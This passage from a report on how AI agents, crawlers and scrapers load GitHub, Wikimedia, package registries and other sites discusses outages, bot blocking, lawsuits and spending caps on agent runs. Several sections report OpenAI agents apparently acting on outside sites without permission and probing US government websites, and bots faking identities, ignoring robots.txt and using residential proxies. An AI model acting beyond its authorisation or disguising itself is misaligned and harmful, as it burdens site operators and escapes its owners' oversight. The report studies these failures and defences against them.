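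GitHub then announced quotas and limits that take effect earlier, to stop one concentrated source of load from using up shared capacity. This suggests that a few users or programs caused the surge. They could have been agents, but a large company uploading its old projects could have the same effect.

Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted two incidents that degraded services in September, and Oleksy's report for October counted eight. The status service behind Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026) copies GitHub's public notices, including minor ones, so its totals are higher:

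| Month in 2026 | Incidents in GitHub's monthly report | Incidents recorded by Pingoru | Hours with an open incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| July | 8 | 27 | 43 |
| August | 5 | 27 | 75 |
| September | 2 | 14 | 46 |
| October | 8 | 25 | 54 |

These totals didn't rise in step with demand. Pingoru recorded 135 hours with an open incident in April, more than in any of the next six months, although GitHub handled about half as many commits that month as in August. The added capacity may have helped, but the totals count an hour of minor delay the same as an hour of complete failure.

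The October notices again describe a mix of causes. On 21 October, increased load on the system that passes events between services delayed pull requests and webhooks during a four-and-a-half-hour incident. The next day, users had trouble loading pull requests and search results until engineers added capacity, and some project updates remained delayed into the night.

Two other October incidents came from GitHub's own automation. On 23 October, the publication of a security warning set off so many events across affected projects that other updates were delayed. GitHub then limited how fast such events can run. On 27 October, engineers moved seven database tables to a new cluster just after a scheduled clean-up deleted about 59 million records. The new copy fell up to an hour behind, and some programs couldn't log in to reach their code.

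APIStatus.watch's *GitHub outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026) records a later failure that affected Actions, Copilot and two other services. GitHub reported signs of recovery after about 20 minutes but had not yet given a cause.

### Scarce capacity at model services

Model services can run short of capacity in the same way, but their requests vary much more in size. A retry late in an agent run can therefore add far more load than one at the beginning. In the earlier fifty-call example, the last call has over twenty times as much input as the first.

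A service can also reject requests before its machines are full. *Incident with Copilot* (2026), a copy of a GitHub status report, describes a failure on 10 February 2026, shortly after GitHub had added Claude Opus 4.6 to Copilot. The launch went smoothly at first, but the next day a surge of traffic from Europe exceeded the model's rate limits. About half of the VS Code users who had chosen the model had agents fail partway through a task. A configuration error prevented a warning about high demand from appearing.

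GitHub ended the incident by adjusting the limits, which suggests that it had some spare capacity and that the immediate problem was a poor forecast of demand. Operators need limits low enough to reduce the risk of overloading the machines for everyone, but not so low that they reject work the machines could have done.

New features can use up shared capacity too. A second *Incident with Copilot* report (2026) describes how, on 19 May, a recently enabled feature made extra calls to a component that several Copilot services shared. The calls stayed within the component's limits until traffic rose during the day. At the peak, about 13% of requests to Copilot's API failed, and about 24% of remote sessions could not start.

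Copilot also depends on models that other companies run, and these are not always reliable. At the peak of an incident on 27 August, more than half of the requests for Kimi K3 failed because of a problem at its provider. Similar failures affected several GPT models on 31 August and Grok models on 3 September. GitHub attributed each failure to the provider without giving a deeper cause, so these incidents are not necessarily evidence of scarce capacity.

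The Kimi failure did not affect users who had let Copilot choose a model, because Copilot sent their requests to a different model. Switching works as long as the other model has spare capacity. If a popular model fails at a busy time, the redirected requests can overload the alternative, just as traffic from a failed data centre can overload the remaining ones.

Delayed status reports can also create extra work. On 20 August, a regional database failure at a cloud supplier delayed the status reports of Copilot's cloud agents for nearly ten hours. The agents completed their tasks, but at least 54 organisations saw out-of-date results. Anyone who assumed a task had failed and started it again would have paid for it twice and added load to an already delayed system.

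### Outages on leading AI platforms

Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports the broadest count of AI outages. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted 51 major disruption days on leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a year earlier. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

Ookla used reports that people in the United States submitted to Downdetector, a website that tracks complaints about online services. It defined a major disruption as a day on which a service received more than ten times its normal number of reports. The total counts each service separately, so a day on which two services had major disruptions counts twice.

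The result for Claude depends heavily on what counts as normal. More than 40% of the quarter's days were over ten times the normal level, which would be impossible if "normal" meant the quarter's average, so the baseline must be quieter days or another period. If it dates from when Claude had far fewer users, user growth would have pushed more days over the threshold even if the service had been equally reliable.

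The definition also makes the platforms hard to rank. A service that normally receives many complaints a day needs a much larger increase to reach ten times its normal level than one that receives few. ChatGPT's two days therefore don't show that it failed less often than Claude.

User reports can reveal a problem quickly. On 17 August, Downdetector recorded a rise in complaints about GitHub from 13:45 UTC, 17 minutes after the outage began. But the reports don't identify the cause, and Ookla notes that a request may fail because of a fault in the AI application, a cloud company, a login system or a network. The increase from six days to 51 is consistent with a shortage of capacity caused by agents, but more frequent software errors or a greater tendency to report them could also explain it.

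The number of reports is also a poor measure of the harm. Pulsetic, which collects user reports as well, received no more than two an hour during the almost eight-hour GitHub outage of 17 August. Agents that work overnight make the measure less reliable, because an owner may not report a failed run until they check the results in the morning, if at all.

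## Load on public websites and data services

Most public websites answer anyone who sends a request, unlike GitHub and the model providers, which have accounts and contracts with their users. When automated traffic grows, the website's operator has to pay for more capacity or turn some visitors away, often without knowing who sent the requests.

### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

AI companies and their customers send several kinds of program to websites. A training crawler follows links and copies pages in bulk for a company to train a model on. A fetcher opens a few pages to help answer a question someone has just asked a chatbot. An agent carries out a task on the site, such as comparing products, filling in a form or querying a database.

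Crawlers, fetchers and agents put load on a site in different ways. Nobody is waiting for a crawler's results, so its owner could run it slowly or at night. A fetcher's traffic rises and falls with people's questions. An agent may repeat requests when its task stalls. Fortune (2026) reported that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key in a public log.

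Crawlers still produce most AI-driven traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises data from Human Security, a company that protects websites against bots. Training crawlers made up 68% of the AI-driven traffic it observed in 2025, while traffic from agents and AI browsers grew quickly but remained a tiny share. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled that year, and human traffic grew by about 3%. Over 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to shops, media and travel sites, so the mix at a library or an encyclopedia may differ.

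Operators can tell these programs apart only if the programs identify themselves. Each request can carry a User-Agent, a text label naming the software that sent it, and several AI companies use different labels for their crawlers and fetchers. But Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a July 2025 presentation, that anyone can fake a label and pretend to be "AIbot". They add that large companies don't always know what their own bots are doing, and that several teams at one company may collect the same data.

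Some bots pose as people. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that large numbers of them got past Wikipedia's detection systems in May and June 2025 and were counted as human readers until the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, re-evaluated its figures. An agent may also look human without any disguise, as with Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the user's own computer, so a shop receives its requests from an ordinary browser on a home connection.

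### Why automated reading costs more

Large websites keep copies of popular pages in caches near their readers, so when a thousand people open the same article, the main data centre may have to send it only once. It may have to send every page to a crawler that opens a thousand obscure articles once each.

Petrillo and Müller reported that bots accounted for 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. If both figures covered the same requests, a bot's request would be about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The true ratio may differ because bots also use programming interfaces (APIs), whose requests don't count as page views.

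Bots also use up capacity that a site keeps for busy days. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* describes what happened in December 2024, when Jimmy Carter died and many people watched a video of his presidential debate with Ronald Reagan. Pages loaded slowly for some users, although Wikimedia's systems can normally handle such a surge. When a site is near its limit, a little more traffic slows it sharply, as happened at GitHub.

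Pages that the server generates on request take more computation to serve than stored ones. Wiki software keeps every version of a page and can show the differences between any two, so an entry with 100 versions has 4,950 possible comparison pages. SemLab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes scrapers following links to these pages on a small research database. By the end of September 2025, the site was receiving about a million requests a day on a machine with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. That is only about twelve requests a second, but the server timed out and needed restarts.

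Database queries can require even more computation. The Wikidata Query Service lets people search Wikidata, a free database of facts, with questions such as which bridges in France are older than the towns around them. To answer, the service may have to compare a very large number of facts. If a client starts one query every second and each takes a minute, 60 of its queries will be running at any time. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of this load, as it is for long agent tasks.

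### Wikimedia's measurements

Wikimedia has published more about its bot traffic than most site operators:

| Published | Finding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bandwidth for multimedia downloads has grown 50% since January 2024 |
| July 2025 | Bots account for 65% of the most expensive traffic and 35% of page views |
| March 2026 | Wikimedia blocks or slows about 25% of automated requests |
| October 2026 | Agents attributed to OpenAI made millions of API requests and hundreds of thousands of database queries |

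The March figure comes from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026), which doesn't make clear whether it is a quarter of all automated requests or a quarter of those from crawlers that break the site's rules. Either way, it amounts to billions of requests a day. The figure depends on Wikimedia's defences as well as its traffic, and the foundation expects it to rise as detection improves.

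The Wikimedia Foundation's October statement, *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), repeats the 50% and 65% figures from 2025, so Wikimedia's newest published estimate of how much costly traffic comes from bots is more than a year old. The statement also presents the 50% as growth in overall bandwidth, although the original finding concerned images, videos and other media files. Estimates of bot traffic are probably too low, because bots that escape detection are counted as people.

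The statement followed reports that agents running in OpenAI's own environment had acted on outside websites without permission. A few million API requests are a tiny share of traffic for a site that blocks or slows up to billions of requests a day. The hundreds of thousands of database queries may have mattered more, since a single query can take far more work than serving a page.

### The Wikidata Query Service, May 2026

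In May 2026, the query service had a partial outage that lasted almost four days and affected its data centre in Virginia but not the one in Dallas. Engineers recorded their investigation in a public ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). On 7 May, they found a group of scrapers overloading the Virginia data centre. After they limited the scrapers' requests, fewer queries timed out, but the data the service searched kept getting more out of date.

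The data was out of date for a separate reason. The service searches a copy of Wikidata, and an updater program continually adds new edits to that copy. The database had its own limits for demanding clients, and it applied them to the updater too, treating it as one of those clients. While scrapers kept the database busy, it rejected the updates, and the copy fell further behind.

This delay then slowed the bots that edit Wikidata, because a safeguard signals them to slow down when the copy is too far out of date. The scrapers therefore hindered maintenance of the data, even though they were only reading it.

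On Friday 8 May, the engineers took the Virginia servers out of service so that the updates could catch up. The delay grew again after the servers returned, and the engineers imposed strict limits on the heaviest users. One engineer had prepared a simple change to exempt the updater from throttling, but didn't want to install it just before a weekend without working out its side effects.

The problem lasted through the weekend because the engineers had missed one scraper. They had based their limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. On Monday, they went through the query service's own logs and found and blocked the scraper, and timeouts returned to normal.

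The engineers didn't explain why the sample had missed it, but a scraper that sends a few very demanding queries would be easy to overlook. A client that sends one query every five seconds sends 17,280 a day, and only about 135 would appear in the sample.

Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarises Wikimedia's later incident report. At the peak, half of outside queries timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old. According to the ticket, by the afternoon of 11 May fewer than 5% of queries were failing and the data was up to date.

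The engineers blamed scrapers but did not name a company. In October, Wikimedia wrote that traffic from OpenAI's agents "may have contributed" to the outage. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not independently verified a connection. Wikimedia has not identified the agents as the scraper that the sample missed.

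The service was also fragile before May. Its database software, Blazegraph, has had no active development since 2018. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes a November 2025 overload in which engineers found no obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools. A more robust service might have handled the same scrapers more easily, but replacing the current one would also cost donors money.

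### Smaller publishers and archives

Small sites usually have less spare capacity and fewer people to investigate problems. The AI news site The Decoder told readers in *Sorry for the outages* that heavy bot traffic had made the site hard to reach since 17 May 2026. Its database connection failed several times over a weekend, and its hosting company blocked one User-Agent. The block reduced bot traffic but also locked out some readers.

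The Decoder wrote that it had Perplexity "in particular on our radar", but it gave no traffic figures, so this is only a suspicion. A bot can also use another company's name.

The museum platform museum-digital (2025) reported that its traffic rose from between 10 and 30 requests a second to about 300 within a year, and was often between 500 and 700 two weeks later. The platform had its least stable week in about four years, and its operators identified scraping as one of two causes.

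### Package registries

A package registry is a public store of packages, the software components that developers build into their own programs. PyPI is the registry for Python, npm for JavaScript and Maven Central for Java. The agent in the earlier bug-fix example uses a registry when it installs a project's packages.

Automated systems often start each job in a fresh container and download all the software packages again. If a company runs 1,000 jobs a day and each needs 300 packages, it downloads 300,000 packages a day. Keeping its own cache would let it download each version of a package only once.

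In September 2025, eight organisations that run or support registries published a joint letter, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). They wrote that companies' automated systems often ran without caches or limits, and that AI agents were adding more wasteful use. Demand at many registries was growing exponentially, while sponsors' support grew at best linearly. The organisations described the situation as "not (yet) a crisis".

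In May 2026, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* predicted more than 10 trillion package downloads for the year, or over a billion an hour. PyPI was gaining almost 900 new packages a day. At that rate it would add about 330,000 in a year, compared with 130,000 in 2025. Registry staff have to store these packages and deal with any that contain malicious code.

OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), a pledge published in September, says downloads from package registries are growing by 30% to 50% a year and attributes most of the growth to coding agents. Funding has stayed flat. If both trends continue, the money available per download will halve in about two to three years. Many registries depend on donated computing credits and teams of two or three people.

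The evidence for growth is stronger than the evidence that agents cause most of it. Registries can count downloads, but agents usually install packages with the same tools as developers and automatic test systems, so the counts usually can't separate them. The published totals are also imprecise. The OpenJS Foundation estimated close to 10 trillion downloads in 2025, so growth of 30% to 50% would mean 13 to 15 trillion in 2026, well above the "over 10 trillion" predicted in May.

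According to CNews' *Репозитории открытого кода на грани выживания* (2026), Brian Fox, chief technology officer of the company that runs Maven Central, said that 1% of internet addresses produce 82% of Maven Central's load. An address can represent a whole company, so better caching at a fairly small number of organisations could remove much of the load, whether it comes from agents or older automated systems.

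### Asking bots to behave

A site can list the pages that bots should avoid in a file called robots.txt. The file is only a request, and a bot can ignore it and read every page on the list. It's still useful for companies that want to follow the site owner's wishes, and it costs almost nothing to publish.

Petrillo and Müller reported that some crawlers ignore Wikimedia's robots.txt and get around its rate limits. They gave no compliance rate, which is hard to measure because a bot that ignores the file may also hide its identity. A study based on declared names would therefore miss some of the least compliant bots. Even a crawler that follows robots.txt can overload a site by requesting permitted pages too quickly.

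Wikimedia noticed a change in bots' behaviour as well as in the volume of their traffic. Search engine crawlers traditionally slowed down when a server returned errors, but many newer bots send requests as fast as they can. Search engines also sent readers to the sites they indexed, whereas chatbots often answer questions without their users visiting the source.

### Blocking bots without blocking readers

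Operators can block a bot by its User-Agent or its internet address, but other people may share either. Wikimedia's engineers had this problem in January 2026, when scrapers disrupted the query service more than once. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation* records the emergency rules they introduced, which blocked an automated program that made just two requests an hour. An engineer apologised, explaining that he had acted hastily while the service was down, and loosened the rules. He later found they were still too strict and loosened them again.

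Wikimedia's requirement that bots identify themselves also caused problems for some research databases that query Wikidata on behalf of their users. Older versions of the database software couldn't attach a suitable label, so Wikimedia exempted them until February 2026. After the exemption ended, one researcher's queries stopped working until he updated his software.

In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*, a company that maintains its own copy of Wikidata reports that Wikimedia blocked its updater even though the program properly identified itself with a name and contact address. Blocking such a program may be counterproductive, because a local copy lets the company run its queries without using Wikimedia's servers.

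In March 2026, Wikimedia announced rate limits across all its APIs (Tweed, 2026, *New global API rate limits*). Clients that identify themselves more reliably receive higher limits, which gives bot owners a reason to identify their bots.

Scrapers can avoid limits on requests from each IP address by using residential proxies, services that send requests through other people's home or mobile connections. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, these services can have hundreds of millions of addresses. A scraper that used one million of them and sent one request a minute through each would make almost 17,000 requests a second. No single address would look busy, and blocking the addresses would also block the households that use them.

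### Proof of work and signed identities

Some sites use proof of work, which makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can open a page. For example, the browser might have to find a number for which a fixed calculation gives a result beginning with four zeros. If each digit of the result can have 16 values, this takes about 65,000 attempts on average, but the server needs only one calculation to check the answer.

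Proof of work adds a little computation to each visit, which adds up for a crawler. If a puzzle takes one second, a million pages require about 278 hours of processor time. At five cents an hour, that costs only about $14, so the method is more likely to stop careless scrapers than well-funded ones. It also delays people with old phones and shuts out harmless programs, such as archiving tools, and readers whose browsers don't run scripts. An agent that controls a normal browser can pass the check the same way a person does.

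Signed identities address the problem of fake labels. A company gives its agent a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request, and the site uses the public key to check that the company's agent sent it. The site can then set different limits for different agents, and complain to the right company when its agent misbehaves.

A signature doesn't show whether an agent will behave well, and it can't identify a bot that doesn't sign its requests. If sites started refusing all unsigned automated traffic, small research projects would have to start signing their requests or lose access. Wikimedia wants AI companies to make their systems easy for site owners to identify, and signatures could meet that request. They might also have shortened the investigation into OpenAI's agents. According to Novaknown, Wikimedia needed research from several outside groups for that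 investigation.

### Charging for access

A site can also charge automated visitors or sell them a more efficient way to get the data. Wikimedia sells high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise. In The Daily Dot's *It's really not fair*, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales argues that donors give money to support Wikipedia, not to subsidise AI companies. He called Google a great customer of the paid service. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that OpenAI has no such arrangement.

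Paid access can raise money and reduce load, because a customer can receive a bulk feed instead of opening millions of pages. But a company has little reason to pay if it can scrape the same content for free, so charging depends on the site's ability to identify and limit bots. Some web infrastructure companies have added payment to their bot controls, so that a crawler receives a price instead of the page it requested.

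Wikimedia also has paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, acknowledges that the deals can look like simple cost recovery, but compares them to the enclosure of common land for private gain. The comparison is weaker while people can still read and reuse the content for free, since the fee is for heavy use of the servers. It would be stronger if free access got worse for small users while large companies paid for a reliable service.

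Registries are considering a similar split. The 2025 letter proposed free access for individuals and paid tiers for high-volume users. ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* lists GitHub, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the companies that signed the 2026 pledge. The signatories said they intend to take part as paying customers, but the pledge doesn't set prices. Several of these companies also sell coding agents, so they would pay for some of the demand their products create.

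### When server load is a legal wrong

Under American law, a site operator can sue over unwanted use of its servers by claiming trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with movable property. Courts have disagreed about how much interference the claim requires.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a company that collected auction listings from eBay and other sites to stop sending its bots to eBay. The bots made about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of the requests eBay received, and there was no proof that they had crashed or noticeably slowed the site. The judge ruled against the company partly because other companies would probably do the same if he allowed it, and their combined traffic could overload eBay.

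The California Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent six mass emails criticising Intel to thousands of its staff. Intel argued that the messages wasted employees' time and that it had told him to stop. The court ruled, by four votes to three, that Intel instead had to show that the emails had damaged its computers or impaired their operation, or were likely to, and that they had done neither.

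The *Hamidi* court distinguished *eBay* as a case about threatened harm to the computers themselves. Since that ruling, an operator in California has a much stronger claim if a bot slows its service than if the bot is merely unwelcome. The *eBay* judge's concern about other companies joining in is also relevant to AI crawlers, because many together can overload a site that could handle any one of them.

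The May outage at Wikidata shows why such a claim can still be hard to prove. Users clearly suffered delays and errors, but Wikimedia would have to show which company's bots caused a meaningful part of the load. When asked whether Wikipedia might sue AI companies, Wales answered "not yet". Registries would face a different problem because they allow the downloads and much of the harm is a larger bill.

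### Current suits against AI companies

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its site to train Claude. The suit claims trespass, along with breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with Reddit's contracts and unfair competition. Anthropic replied that these were really copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear.

Judge Trina Thompson rejected that argument on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back to the state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). She found that each claim, including trespass, involved something more than copying, so copyright law did not displace it. She did not decide whether Anthropic's bots had harmed Reddit's servers.

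Reports from September conflict about what the court decided in Reddit's scraping suit against Anthropic. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) describes a federal ruling of 19 September that let most of the claims continue. In that account, Anthropic won in part on trespass and unjust enrichment, but Reddit may revise both claims. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, instead describes a decision about which court should hear the case. If the first account is right, trespass, the claim most closely related to server burden, is among the weakest in the suit, and Reddit's user agreement has helped Reddit more.

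Rijo mentions an allegation that Anthropic's bots visited Reddit 100,000 times. If that is the total, it is about the number of requests Bidder's Edge made to eBay in a single day. To meet the *Hamidi* standard, Reddit would probably need evidence that the visits slowed its systems or affected them in some other way.

Another case concerns who is responsible for an agent's visits to a website. Amazon sued Perplexity under computer-fraud laws because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon for users. Perplexity argued that its computers never entered Amazon's systems. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court largely accepted this argument in 2026. The court found that the users had accessed the site, and it lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity from offering the agent on Amazon.

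That ruling didn't concern server load, and a court might assign responsibility differently in a trespass case. If courts followed it, a site overloaded by thousands of users' agents might have to pursue the users, each of whom caused only a little of the traffic. The ruling would help a company less if its agents visited sites from its own systems without a user's request, as Wikimedia alleges of OpenAI.

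OpenAI has dealt with that activity largely outside court. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls misaligned agent activity, according to Novaknown. One of its grounds for notice is that agents impaired a service's availability. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

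## Spending limits on an agent run

A website can only react to an agent's requests after they arrive. The agent's owner can act earlier, because every model call and tool call goes through the host, which can refuse to make the next one. How well this works depends on what the host checks and when it checks.

### Counting steps, checking costs and reserving money

The simplest limit is on the number of steps. The host counts each model call as a step and stops the run at, say, 20. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight frameworks for building agents. All eight offered step limits and timeouts, but none had a built-in monetary budget.

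A step limit ends an endless loop, but the cost of a run can still vary widely. In the earlier example, the agent starts with a context of 5,000 tokens and each tool result adds 2,000. Twenty calls use 480,000 input tokens, which cost $3.84 at Claude Fable 5.2's uncached price. If the tool results are ten times as large, 20 calls cost $31.20.

A host can instead keep a running total of the run's cost in money. After each call, it adds the cost of the tokens that the provider reports, and it stops the run once the total reaches the cap. Because the host checks the total only after each call, a run can exceed the cap.

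The host can avoid this by reserving the maximum cost before each call. It counts the tokens it is about to send, adds the longest answer it will allow, and works out what both would cost. If that is more than the remaining budget, it doesn't make the call. If the call costs less than the reserved amount, the host returns the difference to the budget.

Suppose an agent has a cap of $1.00 and has spent $0.85, and its next call may cost up to $0.25:

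| Control | What the host does | Highest possible total after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Makes the call if any steps remain | $1.10, and more with every further step |
| Cost check after each call | Makes the call because $0.85 is below the cap, then stops | $1.10 |
| Reservation before each call | Refuses the call because only $0.15 remains | $0.85 |

### How the three controls performed

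In June 2026, Khan compared these controls on a reproduction of a real failure, in which an agent keeps retrying after an error. The cap was $0.0054, little enough for a few calls to use up. Each combination of control and model ran ten times. The table gives average total spending as a percentage of the cap:

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
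| CrewAI, limit of 5 | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check inside the agent program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check in LiteLLM, a gateway to model providers | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Even with a limit of five steps, CrewAI running Claude Haiku 4.5 spent almost 14 times the cap. Its runs with Llama failed because the model wrote malformed tool requests and CrewAI's internal retries ran out before the step limit could apply.

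The cost checks allowed one call that crossed the cap and blocked the next. The excess looks large because a single call was expensive relative to the small cap. With a cap of $5 and calls costing five cents each, the same checks could overshoot by at most 1%. That is good enough for many owners, provided no single call can be very expensive.

Reservation always kept spending within the cap, but the 0% for Claude means the host refused even the first call, because its cautious estimate of the cost already exceeded the cap. In separate runs without a cap, the same model stopped on its own after spending an average of 66% of what the cap would have allowed, so reservation may have blocked runs that the owner could afford.

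Khan also tested a cap of $0.02 with Claude Sonnet 4. The other five controls each exceeded it in all 30 of their runs, and reservation never did. Those 30 runs were almost identical because the model's randomness setting was zero, so they are closer to one observation than to 30. In a further 160 runs with different settings, which are better evidence, reservation never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

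His program is written in Rust, a language with unusually strict checks on how a program handles its data. For a single agent, however, the quality of the cost estimate matters much more than the choice of language. A four-line counter in Python did just as well as his program when it used the same estimate, while another Python version with a cruder estimate reached 168% of the cap with Claude and 153% with Llama.

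### What the guarantee assumes

The argument for reservation is short. Let *r* be the amount the host reserves for a call, *c* the call's actual cost and *B* the cap. If *c* ≤ *r* for every call, and the host never lets the reservations add up to more than *B*, then:

Sum of all *c* ≤ sum of all *r* ≤ *B*

The difficult part is making sure that no call costs more than its reservation. Khan lists several assumptions behind this, and each can fail:

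| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The host never underestimates the input | The provider adds text to the request or changes how it divides text into tokens |
| The provider bills for no more output than the host allowed | A reasoning model produces hidden tokens that the limit doesn't cover |
| The provider reports usage correctly | The final usage report never arrives, for example because the host cancelled an answer halfway |
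| Prices stay the same during the run | The provider raises a price |

Hidden reasoning is the most serious problem because, by Khan's estimate, it uses 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible output. Suppose a host allows 1,000 output tokens at $40 per million and reserves 4 cents for them. If the model also produces 20,000 hidden tokens outside that limit, the total output costs 84 cents. Some providers let the host set a separate limit on reasoning, and the host can include its cost in the reservation. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents per call.

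Wrong usage reports are harder to notice because the host's own records look correct. In a simulation by Khan, when the provider reported only half of the real usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, by 14% on average. When it reported only a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. In the second case, comparing the records with the real bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the cap to 593 and the average excess to 23%.

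A cautious estimate also leaves money unused. The default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. If a call costs $0.05 and the host reserves $0.25 for it, a run with a $1.00 cap stops after 16 calls because the remaining $0.20 is less than the reservation. Counting tokens with the provider's own method brings the reservation to within about 10% of the real cost, but in these tests it added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call.

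In a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, the host had 40 small tasks and a spending cap of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks, refused the other 18 and spent just over 4 cents. Without the cap, all 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents.

### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it if they all check the balance before any of them has recorded its spending. For example, if $0.85 of a $1.00 budget has been spent, two sub-agents could each see $0.15 left and make a call that costs $0.12, bringing the total to $1.09.

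One fix is to lock the shared count so that only one sub-agent at a time can check the balance and record a reservation. After one sub-agent reserves $0.12, only $0.03 is left, so the host refuses the other's call. The lock lasts only through the check and reservation, so the model calls can still run at the same time.

The other fix is to split the budget before delegating. Each sub-agent gets $0.075 and can't spend the other's share. This is also safe, but neither can afford a $0.12 call, although their combined budget would cover one.

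Khan tested these methods with three sub-agents that each made one call. A call cost $0.00023, and the host reserved $0.00031 for it:

| Method | Cap | Calls made | Total spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared count without a lock | $0.00060 | 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared count with a lock | $0.00060 | 1 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget | $0.00060 | 0 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
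| Split budget | $0.00100 | 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |

A locked count makes better use of a small budget than splitting it does, but it allocates the budget first come, first served. When four sub-agents shared a locked budget in the Rig trial, one made 11 calls and another made two. Splitting the budget is better when every part of a task has to get done and the budget is large enough for each share to cover at least one full reservation.

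Rust's compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or keeps using it after handing it on, so a programmer can't make either mistake by forgetting a lock. But this protection works only within one running program, not across an agent service spread over several machines. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue of budget overruns uses Rust, and for Python developers a correctly written lock gives the same result.

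*Agent Contracts*, a paper from January 2026, gives a general rule for splitting a budget among agents. A contract states an agent's inputs, outputs and tools, what resources it may use and how much of each, how long it may take, what counts as success and what ends the run. It can set several limits at once, such as 100,000 tokens, 10 web searches and $5, and the run ends when any of them is used up. An agent that delegates work has to write contracts for its sub-agents, and their budgets can't add up to more than the agent itself has.

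The rule also applies whenever a sub-agent delegates, so adding levels of delegation doesn't increase the total budget. In the earlier example of a run that grew to 156 agents, a limit of 20 steps per agent allowed 3,120 steps in total. Under this rule, a limit of 200 steps for the first agent would apply to all 156 agents combined.

Ye and Tan reduce the waste from splitting a budget among agents by holding back a reserve, typically 10% to 15%, and collecting what agents leave unused. For example, if three agents share 100,000 tokens, the host keeps 10,000 and gives each agent 30,000. If one agent finishes after using 18,000, the other two can share its unused 12,000 and the 10,000 in reserve, which gives them 22,000 tokens beyond their own shares.

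In a test on 50 research topics, the agents' shares of the budget never added up to more than the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget before the host stopped it. The rule controls how the host divides the budget, but checking usage after each call can be too late to keep an agent within its share. Ye and Tan acknowledge that contracts can't prevent a single call from going over budget. Khan found that their software did stay within a cap when the program checked every call in advance.

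### When a cap stops useful work

The main objection to caps is that they stop agents with long jobs as well as runaway ones. In Smékal's experiment with coding agents, almost all the runs he had cut off at 60 turns finished when he allowed 120. When Zhang and colleagues limited agents to five tool-using turns in a row, the limit interrupted all 60 of their workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps.

Ye and Tan tested spending limits on 70 programming problems, using one agent to write code and another to test it and send it back for revisions. With limits, average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and the agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. The difference could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

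The token cap itself probably accounted for little of this saving, because at 50,000 tokens it was well above what the average unlimited run used. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and the host reported how much budget they had left. Much of the saving came from avoiding a few very large runs. Without limits, the standard deviation of token use per run was about 73,000, twice the average.

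A host can also look for signs of trouble other than a run's length. Zhang and colleagues made their step limit depend on how fast the context was growing. The revised limit no longer interrupted any of the 60 long workflows, although seven of them hit a separate cap of $0.10. Together with the other limits, it still stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed.

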